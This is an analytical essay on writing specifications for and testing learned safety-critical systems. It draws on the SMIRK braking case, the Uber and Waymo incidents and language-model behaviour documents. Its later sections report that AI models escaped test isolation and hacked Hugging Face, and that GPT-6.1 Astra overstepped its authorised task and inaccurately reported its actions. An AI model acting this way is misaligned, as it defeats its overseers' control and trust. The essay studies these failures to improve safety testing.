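For functions that do need a learned system, the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) replaces the missing rule with a series of more modest documents. Engineers begin with a safety requirement for the whole system and work out what the learned component must contribute. They turn this into measurable targets, and then into requirements for the data. They must justify each step, because the explicit requirements may leave out much of what people intend, a difference the guidance calls the "semantic gap".

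*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator and is designed to avoid hitting pedestrians on rural roads. Its developers published the requirements, data, tests and safety case, and warned against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's developers began with a workshop that identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance of correcting it. The developers covered both hazards with a single safety goal, that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers can learn from this kind of hazard analysis which errors matter, but not how to recognise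 a pedestrian.

The developers then wrote an operational design domain. SMIRK has to work on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Like the application domain that Nessler and colleagues want developers to define before they sample, this limits the claim to the stated conditions. It doesn't reduce the danger outside them. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person lying in the road is outside the specification, although the hazard is the same.

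The next requirement was that the learned component must identify the pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. The developers took the four seconds from an earlier system and confirmed the figure by calculating braking distances, which is close to a real derivation. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range the developers chose for most of their targets. The fit isn't exact, because the domain allows a pedestrian to run towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, and that pedestrian would be about 94 metres away when the four seconds begin.

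The permitted error rates were not derived this way. The table lists the four main targets, where each number came from, and the result on the images reserved for the final independent check.

| Target | Origin of the number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study | 3.2% |
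| False alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | Inspired by an earlier study | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | Adapted from an earlier specification | 2.3% |

The written requirement for the last target allows 1%. The developers' result was 2.3%, which fails that requirement, but they recorded a pass because they compared it with a limit of 3%.

To derive a miss rate from a tolerable risk, engineers would need a calculation like this:

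tolerated deaths per hour = encounters per hour × P(system misses) × P(driver fails to brake) × P(collision kills)

Suppose that a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours of driving, that the driver fails to brake one time in ten, and that one collision in ten is fatal. If society tolerates one such death in 100 million hours, the system may miss one encounter in 100. Engineers can estimate the first three figures from accident data and driving studies, but the tolerated death rate is a moral and political judgement. The AMLAS guidance suggests taking criteria for acceptable risk from an existing system, an existing standard or the views of experts and users.

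Even then, the result would be a rate per encounter, while SMIRK's 7% is a rate per image. At ten images a second, the system has 40 chances to detect the pedestrian in four seconds. If misses are independent, missing 7% of images will hardly ever matter. If the network misses the same 7% of people in every image, the system will fail to brake for seven people in 100. The target for five-image sequences partly addresses this by limiting misses that occur close together.

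### What the braking tests showed

The data requirements are the part of the specification that directly addresses training. Under the AMLAS guidance, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. SMIRK's data therefore had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every speed from 0 to 15 km/h. The developers generated 616 scenarios with each of eight simulated figures, including a child and a construction worker.

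Requirements like these can reveal a gap before anyone trains a network. In the guidance's example, a system must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check will find the empty ones, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. But the check covers only the listed dimensions, and the guidance states that completeness is impossible for most practical systems.

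"Balanced" also requires a choice of values. Adult men make up 39% of the Swedish population but 57% of the pedestrians who die in collisions with vehicles. Adult women make up 38% of the population and 31% of those deaths. SMIRK's developers modelled their data on the deaths, then raised the share of women to avoid a gender bias, which gave 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. All three distributions are defensible, and each gives a different average miss rate for the same network.

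SMIRK has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data, to prevent ghost braking. In the final check, it reduced false alarms from 0.21% to 0.015% of images within 80 metres, but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The "if and only if" in the safety goal rules out both kinds of error, but the goal doesn't specify how to trade one against the other. These rates are also averages, which can hide a group for which the system works badly.

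Most of the new misses were of the construction worker, the only adult male figure in the final check, who did not appear in the training data. Misses of him rose from 54 images to 2,600. The published counts imply that nearly all of these misses were within 50 metres. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them. This is above the 7% limit, but SMIRK passed because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. Under a separate requirement, the component must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but that requirement has no numerical limit. The developers examined children as the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK missed under 1% of them within 50 metres.

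Once the cage has rejected something as an anomaly, it also keeps treating it as one for the rest of the approach, so wrongly rejecting a person once can cancel the braking for them. A miss rate per image is a poor guide to how often this would happen.

Last, the developers tested the whole car in the simulator. Six variables, including the pedestrian's position, appearance and speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The developers reduced these to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. These scenarios would probably expose a fault that depends on two conditions but might miss one that depends on three. The developers then ran the scenarios again with small random changes.

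SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 original scenarios, including four with the construction worker. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had hardly slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. Both count as passes because SMIRK only has to start braking to pass. This criterion is a poor measure of whether pedestrians survive, but it is reasonable for testing the detector, since no detector can stop a car that is already too close.

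The repeated scenarios also passed, bringing the total to 50 runs with pedestrians and no failure to start braking. The developers chose these scenarios deliberately, so the 3/n limit does not apply. Even if they had drawn the scenarios at random from real encounters, 50 clean runs would only have put the failure probability below about 6%.

### Human performance and forbidden outcomes

When nobody can define the right answer, engineers can require a learned system to be right as often as a competent person. For a system that looks for cancer in X-rays, the AMLAS guidance suggests basing the required rates of correct and false diagnoses on what human experts achieve and how closely a clinician will check the output. Engineers can set these rates without defining a tumour, and patients and doctors can understand them.

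Experts disagree, and the measured error rate depends on how their disagreements are resolved. The guidance cites a study of retinal images in which three specialists first settled each diagnosis by majority vote and later by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels. Matching the human average also doesn't show which cases the machine gets wrong. A doctor and a network may both miss 5% of tumours, but if the network's misses all come from one type of scanner, the risk falls entirely on patients at the hospitals that use it.

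Human performance includes judgement about risk as well as accuracy. A driver continually judges how much risk is acceptable, and society holds the driver responsible for that judgement. According to the guidance, designers who give the task to a machine will probably have to interpret the acceptable risk in advance, usually through repeated discussions between experts in the field and machine learning developers.

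Engineers can also specify what must not happen. "The car must not hit anyone" needs no definition of a pedestrian in pixels, and a simulator can detect a collision automatically. Salay and colleagues propose a related measure, a "safety envelope", which restricts the learned component to choosing among actions already known to be safe. An ordinary program can enforce the envelope, so engineers can review that part line by line.

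A prohibition can rule out an outcome even if nobody has listed its causes, but it doesn't specify how to avoid that outcome. A car that never moves would satisfy a prohibition on hitting people, so a useful specification also needs positive requirements, which bring back the problem of recognition. The envelope has the same problem if its definition of a safe action depends on where the pedestrians are.

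### Written rules for language models

Users may ask a chat assistant about anything, so it has no equivalent of a simple driving scenario such as a dry rural road with one pedestrian. An unsafe answer can also look like a helpful one. Companies have responded by writing down how they want their models to behave. A commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* says that writing a "giant spec" is a large part of the safety work on systems such as ChatGPT. The spec covers requests for a bioweapon, medical questions and questions about whether the model is conscious, and it grows as models become more capable.

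OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules normally override those of a developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's override the user's. It also contains example conversations with better and worse answers. Anthropic publishes a constitution that explains the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. It includes a few absolute prohibitions but leaves much more to the model's judgement.

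Both documents partly serve as a functional specification. Testers can compare a model's answers with them, and anyone can argue that a rule is wrong before a model acts on it. However, they are more like SMIRK's rule about appearance than its 7% limit, because they describe the desired behaviour without setting a tolerated failure rate. A tester who finds one bad answer in 100,000 can show that the model broke a rule, but cannot determine from the document whether the model is safe enough.

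Rules may also conflict, since two rules that are clear separately can require different answers to the same request. A document with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict. Ranking the rules resolves some conflicts, but somebody still has to decide which rules apply. For instance, a company may want its model to give nurses full information about overdoses and to withhold it from people who might harm themselves. If a nurse and a person in danger type the same words, no rule based on the text alone will treat both correctly. The writers can choose one answer for both or have the model ask a question first.

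Testing against these documents also requires a person or another model as the oracle that judges each answer, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a medical answer was cautious enough.

### Can anyone specify an open-ended agent?

Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued for years that AI safety needs more conventional engineering. In a March 2021 post, which a commentator collected in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he wrote that safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough to "get there". He called their wholesale rejection one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In December 2022 he urged the field to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of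 application.

By April 2023, Achiam had given examples of what developers would have to decide, such as how a model should make financial decisions without risking enormous losses and how much computing power it could allocate to its own retraining. For each area, they would build datasets and constraints and turn them into training objectives. Achiam argued that general strategies, such as trying to detect whether a model seeks power, were useless compared with detailed knowledge of the decisions it would make. That December, he noted with approval that alignment researchers had begun to talk about building a specification.

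Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, replied in February 2026. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering company where colleagues built equipment such as a sensor package for a probe to the Sun's outer atmosphere. He observed this high-reliability work but did not do it himself. As Byrnes describes it, engineers know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance. Their tests produce a great deal of data to compare with those predictions, so even a test that the device passes can reveal something its designers had not understood.

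Byrnes argues that nobody can meet the first condition for an open-ended agent. Engineers can specify what a sensor measures, how often and with how much noise, but they cannot write a similar list for an AGI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it too could do useful things nobody had thought of.

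He still thinks AI developers need engineering discipline. Such an agent would have to work the first time, and he considers the practices he lists the bare minimum for that. He suggests that a specification would have to describe the agent's motivation or disposition instead of its individual actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write one or test against it. Anthropic's constitution is closer to this idea than a list of permitted answers is, but describing a disposition doesn't establish that a trained model has it.

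Society tells entrepreneurs what they may not do, rather than how to run their companies. Byrnes argues that this approach would not solve the design problem for AGI, because nobody knows how to build one that reliably obeys even "don't break the law". An agent that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, the list could just as well be "Don't do bad things", and making it 300 pages long would not make the design problem easier.

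This is a good argument about how to build such an agent, but a weaker one about how to test it. Testers may disagree about whether an agent did something bad, but they can usually agree on whether it transferred money without approval or copied itself to another computer. A long list of specific prohibitions therefore gives testers better oracles, even if it doesn't make the agent want to obey. The tests would still not cover harmful acts that nobody listed.

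Another commenter proposed setting aside the whole agent and making models highly reliable at narrow tasks, with a success rate such as 99.99%. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 km/h and then driving it fast in cold rain. He accepts that a language model might do a specific thing in a specific situation 99.99% of the time, but he calls this reliability rather than robustness, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. As evidence that language models lack robustness, he points out that nobody has yet made one that users could not "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules.

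His objection depends on a difference between test and use, which is the δ of the earlier calculation. For some narrow tasks, engineers can make that difference harmless by checking every output in service. One commenter gives the example of an AI that writes mathematical proofs. A conventional program can act as the oracle and check each proof against a complete specification, so a wrong proof does no damage even if the problem is unlike anything in the tests. The proposal is much less convincing for advice, negotiation or management, where no such checker exists.

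Some people propose redundancy, so that if one copy of an agent in 1,000 misbehaves, the rest can stop it. This protects against failures that occur independently, as many hardware failures do. But copies of one model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian detectors that use different models and different training sets, so that a disagreement can reveal an error.

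The commentator who collected Achiam's posts objects on economic grounds that specialised systems suit well-specified tasks in well-specified areas, but customers want general agents that take vague instructions and pursue their interests broadly. Achiam himself wrote that the market "explicitly wants" to give AI power and that a safety strategy which depends on withholding it would fail. Byrnes underestimates how practical Achiam's area-by-area specifications are for decisions that companies already delegate to models, because people can list many of those decisions and say what a bad one looks like. But the list for an agent that chooses its own tasks would have to cover decisions that nobody yet knows it will make.

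## Would a written specification have caught the failures seen so far?

A written specification prevents a failure only if it names the dangerous condition, testers try that condition, and somebody fixes the faults they find. A condition counts as named here if a written rule that the system had to meet covers it, whether the rule comes from an engineer or a law.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

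On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

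The software predicted where an object would go partly from its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and could predict that the person would cross only from their measured speed and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been.

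| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
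| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

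Much of this was visible in the design. The car's automatic braking could reach 7 m/s² but could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds left. A reviewer could have worked this out on paper, and could also have read the rules behind the missing goal and the discarded history. Only the wavering classification looks like behaviour that nobody can read from a design document.

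A careful specification for Uber's self-driving system would almost certainly have included jaywalking pedestrians, because Uber already trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Yet the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software's requirements left the condition out, so this failure belongs with those in which nobody had specified the condition.

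Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If each trip were an independent test, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian would put the probability of hitting one below about six in 100,000 per trip. But that limit would apply to the car and its operator together. When an operator brakes to avoid a jaywalker, the fault stays hidden unless somebody studies why the operator had to brake. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars in the 18 months or so before the crash, and the car didn't hit a pedestrian in any of them.

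Naming the condition might not have been enough. A rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere does not help a person whom the software classifies as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. One passage of the NTSB report attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk. If that is right, such a rule might have helped more, but the report's analysis treats the two as separate limitations.

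After the crash, Uber made several changes at once. The software could now predict pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its class changed, and no longer waited a second before braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

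The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The Volvo's own emergency braking was a simpler protection, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An independent braking system can compensate for a condition that is missing from the main system's specification.

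### A duty already written in law

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. The rule is short and public, and cameras on many buses record the drivers who break it. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, nevertheless had to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again too early.

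Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

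The law required vehicles to stay stopped for school buses, but it did not rank that duty against Waymo's own rule about getting out of the way of priority vehicles. Behaviour documents for language models also have this problem of conflicting rules. A reviewer comparing the two rules could have noticed that both applied to school buses and asked which should take precedence. Waymo in effect answered that question when it updated the software so that it no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped.

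It would have been harder to foresee when the conflict would matter. The feature existed before August, but Waymo says it didn't cause this behaviour then. A change to a different part of the software exposed the conflict. The recall report doesn't specify whether the new predictor is a learned component. If it is, nobody could have told from its design which waiting cars it would now treat as obstructions.

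Waymo's earlier mileage was little help, because the first 100 million miles came before the August release. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's system had passed that total in July and was adding about two million miles a week. NHTSA asked how the system was designed to comply with school-bus laws and how well it did so, which covers both the specification and the behaviour.

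We can roughly estimate how many tests it would take to find the fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025. In January 2026, its chief safety officer said that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If "thousands" means 2,000, the cars had about 14,000 encounters in those seven weeks, and about one in 1,200 led to a citation. At that rate, testers drawing ordinary encounters at random would need about 3,600 to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and a run of 300 would probably show none. The true failure rate may be much higher, because violations can go uncited, as the first known one did on 22 September.

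A tester who knew about the conflict would need far fewer runs. They would test a car already waiting for a bus, with the bus placed so that the car seems to be in its way. The recall report does not describe the tests that Waymo ran on the August release, so it is unclear whether they left out school buses or included them in the wrong arrangement. Either way, of these failures, this one comes closest to being a named condition that no one tested.

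Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it described as successful validation. But the violations continued. By early December, the Austin school district had documented 19, including five after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that it had updated the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the later ones. By late January, the district's count had risen to 23.

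A violation on 12 January 2026 happened differently. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

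The conflict between the two rules seems to have played no part in this failure. The car stopped correctly, and a person then gave it a wrong answer. Waymo could therefore remove one cause and still break the same law through another. Even a flawless ranking of rules works only if the car or a person recognises that the bus has its signals on.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were on holiday for part of that time. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still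 running school bus stop signs*, the regulator aims to identify the causes of the later incidents. Until it does, those violations fit best among the faults that people knew about and did not fully fix.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

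They breached a simple limit: a model under test must stay inside the test environment and must not touch anyone else's systems. OpenAI had built controls to enforce this isolation, so stating the limit hardly required a more detailed specification.

OpenAI also had evidence that its models would cross the limit. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Missing a sign is a failure of the test oracle. A written list of events that count as an escape might have helped staff catch the signs they missed, but it would not have helped with those they saw and did not act on.

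The evidence about this earlier period comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident at the company's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they were asked to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore can't independently confirm what OpenAI could have learned in May or June. OpenAI's admission that it ignored warnings is credible because it had little reason to invent them, but there may have been others it didn't find.

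OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If this is right, OpenAI already had a suitable detector but had not deployed it where it was needed. However, the claim was made after the incident, and a detector that recognises one known breach may miss others.

A research model crossed the same kind of limit on 20 September when it reached a public chatbot, an incident that led OpenAI to halt training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection worked this time, but the isolation failed again. OpenAI had already named this condition and seen it happen, but had not removed it.

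### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's internal tests also led it to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. The company had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

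These tests had written requirements of a kind to measure against, such as "stay within the authorised task" and "report accurately what you did". A tester can often check these by comparing the model's actions with its instructions and its report. Testers could also compare the model with its predecessor. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A developer can establish that a new model is worse than the old one without first deciding what failure rate is acceptable.

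Training had improved the model in another respect. Mint reports that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. As with Waymo's two rules about buses, each aim is reasonable on its own. A specification could state which should take priority when they conflict, but OpenAI would still need tests to find out whether the trained model follows that ranking.

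Outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard was, because OpenAI did not name the two evaluations. These news reports rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* article, so they do not corroborate one another. The decision also does not show that the earlier model was free of such faults. According to Mint, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute.

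The case is still good evidence for behavioural testing. OpenAI looked for particular kinds of misconduct, found them, and kept the model from the public. It had also found misconduct before the Hugging Face breach, so the two cases differ mainly in what the company did with the result. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra just before a release, when somebody had to decide whether to go ahead, whereas the warnings in May and June came up during research, which could continue without that decision.

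### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Nobody can calculate from a few chosen cases how often a specification would prevent a failure. Three of these cases became public because a person died, a car broke the law on camera, or a company broke into another company's systems. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many dangerous conditions specifications removed before anybody was at risk, and how many are still hidden. The first number is mostly in companies' private records, and no one knows the second.

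Naming a condition in advance is also harder than these cases make it look. Investigators try to finish with a description of what went wrong, and once that description exists, it seems obvious that somebody should have written it down earlier. Before the crash in Tempe, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have been an obvious entry in a hazard analysis, but a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road while the software reclassified her several times would not have been.

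Tests that catch faults are probably underreported. A company has little reason to announce each fault it finds and fixes privately, and The Free Press Journal calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. A list of public incidents will therefore include too few of the faults that testing caught.

Some incidents don't fit any one category. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo announced a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars had a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something blocked the officer from view before the collision. The duty to obey an officer was already a written rule. It is not public whether Waymo had specified or tested what the car should do when it can no longer see the officer.

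## Which parts of the safety standards do not transfer?

Engineers who look for dangerous conditions usually follow IEC 61508 for industrial equipment, ISO 26262 for cars, and DO-178C for airborne software. Committees wrote these standards for programs that people write line by line. Much of what the standards require also works for a neural network, but many of the steps that expose hidden fault conditions in ordinary software do not.

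### Rigour in place of measurement

Salay and Czarnecki reduce ISO 26262's treatment of software to the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptably low. This principle does not depend on measuring the program's failure rate. A risk assessment gives each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and the level determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method. At ASIL C, for example, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully when an error occurs, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

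This is a sensible approach when nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate a very low failure rate. But it works only if engineers have reason to believe that the methods produce reliable software. For ordinary programs they have extensive experience, as the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges (reprinted unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). For machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki found in 2018 that practitioners had not yet agreed on most best practices. Even if a team followed every practice it knew of, an assessor would still have little basis for inferring a failure rate.

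Learning can also go wrong even when everyone has followed the process. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes three sources of error. The chosen kind of model may be unable to represent the right function. The training data are only a sample, so the model that fits them best may not be the best model for the world. And the training algorithm may not find the best model available. Careful developers can reduce all three errors, but no equivalent of a code review can show that any of them is zero.

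A learned component comes with a measured error rate, which ordinary software often lacks. This fits badly with ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki interpret its testing requirements to mean that every failed test is serious, whatever the ASIL. The standard tolerates a small failure rate in hardware, but a programmer can always correct a program that gives the wrong output on a known input. Developers of a neural network normally expect some failures on the test set and release the network anyway. If the developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had followed that rule, they would have had to examine 2,600 missed images of the construction worker.

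### How many methods still apply?

If rigour means following a list of methods, it matters how many of them are usable. Salay and colleagues reviewed the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and counted 75 techniques, 34 for individual units of software and the rest for the architecture that connects them. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the unit-level techniques into those that work as they are, those that need adapting, and those that do not apply.

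About 40% of the techniques, roughly 14 of the 34, did not apply. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, since a trained network has no variable names. A walk-through of the program would need adapting. Most of the techniques that carry over unchanged are black-box methods, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range. One exception is fault injection, in which engineers break connections or change weights at random, much as they would corrupt the memory of an ordinary program. Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends also carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

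Salay and Czarnecki later did a more detailed count, which found 83 methods in the same edition. They separated two properties of learned components that cause trouble: the lack of a specification, and the lack of an implementation that people can read. For each ASIL, they gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2, and calculated

score = total weight of the methods that still apply ÷ total weight of all the methods

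The table gives the average over the four levels. "Verification" covers methods such as inspection and static analysis, which check a design or program without relying on test runs alone.

| What the component lacks | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| A readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and readability, and the published scores do not cover that combination. We can still estimate how much of the standard remains if we assume that a method which survives each loss separately also survives both together. Among the testing methods, losing the specification removes 48% by weight and losing readability removes 3%, so between 49% and 52% remains. Among the verification methods, which check the design, between zero and 26% remains.

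These percentages don't measure how much safety is lost. Losing a rule that limits the use of pointers hardly matters, because the mistake it prevents can't occur in a network's weights, but losing inspection matters a great deal. Salay and colleagues also point out that the standard is biased towards languages such as C and Java, which makes it hard to accept programs in other mature styles, such as functional programming. They suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique rather than prescribe the technique itself, for instance by requiring "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. This would remove the bias towards particular languages, but developers would still need a technique that makes a large network clear.

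### From the requirement to the weights

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each refinement against the previous one. Salay and Czarnecki note that other fields, including aerospace, make the same assumption. It fails for pedestrian recognition because no rule connects the requirement "identify pedestrians" to the network, so engineers cannot check that step.

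However, this depends on the task more than on the technology. TR 5469 points to standards for industrial safety sensors that define the detection of a person in terms of measurements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can split such a definition into software functions and trace each one, whether or not a neural network carries it out. The report also describes a warehouse robot that moves materials. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, which gives the distance to each point in the scene. Ordinary software converts this into a three-dimensional view and stops the robot if something is where it should not be. Engineers can measure the correct distance to a shelf, so this network has a much better specification than a pedestrian detector. But they cannot tell from the specification on which images the network will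 get the distance wrong.

Traceability has a similar limit. A reviewer of ordinary software can check it in both directions, from requirements to code and from code to requirements. For a learned component, the first of these checks has a reasonable counterpart in the data. TR 5469 lists four things to establish about it:

- The data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis.
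- For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- For each of those situations, the test data are large and varied enough to cover the possible states of the trained system.
- The results stay stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

If the hazard analysis mentions children in the rain, a reviewer can confirm that the data set includes them. But the reviewer cannot trace each weight back to a requirement, which is the check that could have caught the maintenance mode.

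Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is another way to find functions that nobody requested. ISO 26262 requires it, as do the aviation guidelines. According to TR 5469, efficient testing depends on a correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the program. For example, if a requirement treats wet and dry roads differently, the code probably has a branch for each, and a branch that no test reaches suggests a missing case. Most learned systems lack this correspondence.

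Deep networks also typically have no branching statements. A simple image classifier does the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a developer can bring statement coverage of its code close to 100% with a single picture and learn nothing about the weights. Salay and Czarnecki note that the usual branch measures apply directly to decision trees, whose branches a tester can see. For neural networks they suggest measures such as neuron coverage, but later experiments found these to be poor guides to faults.

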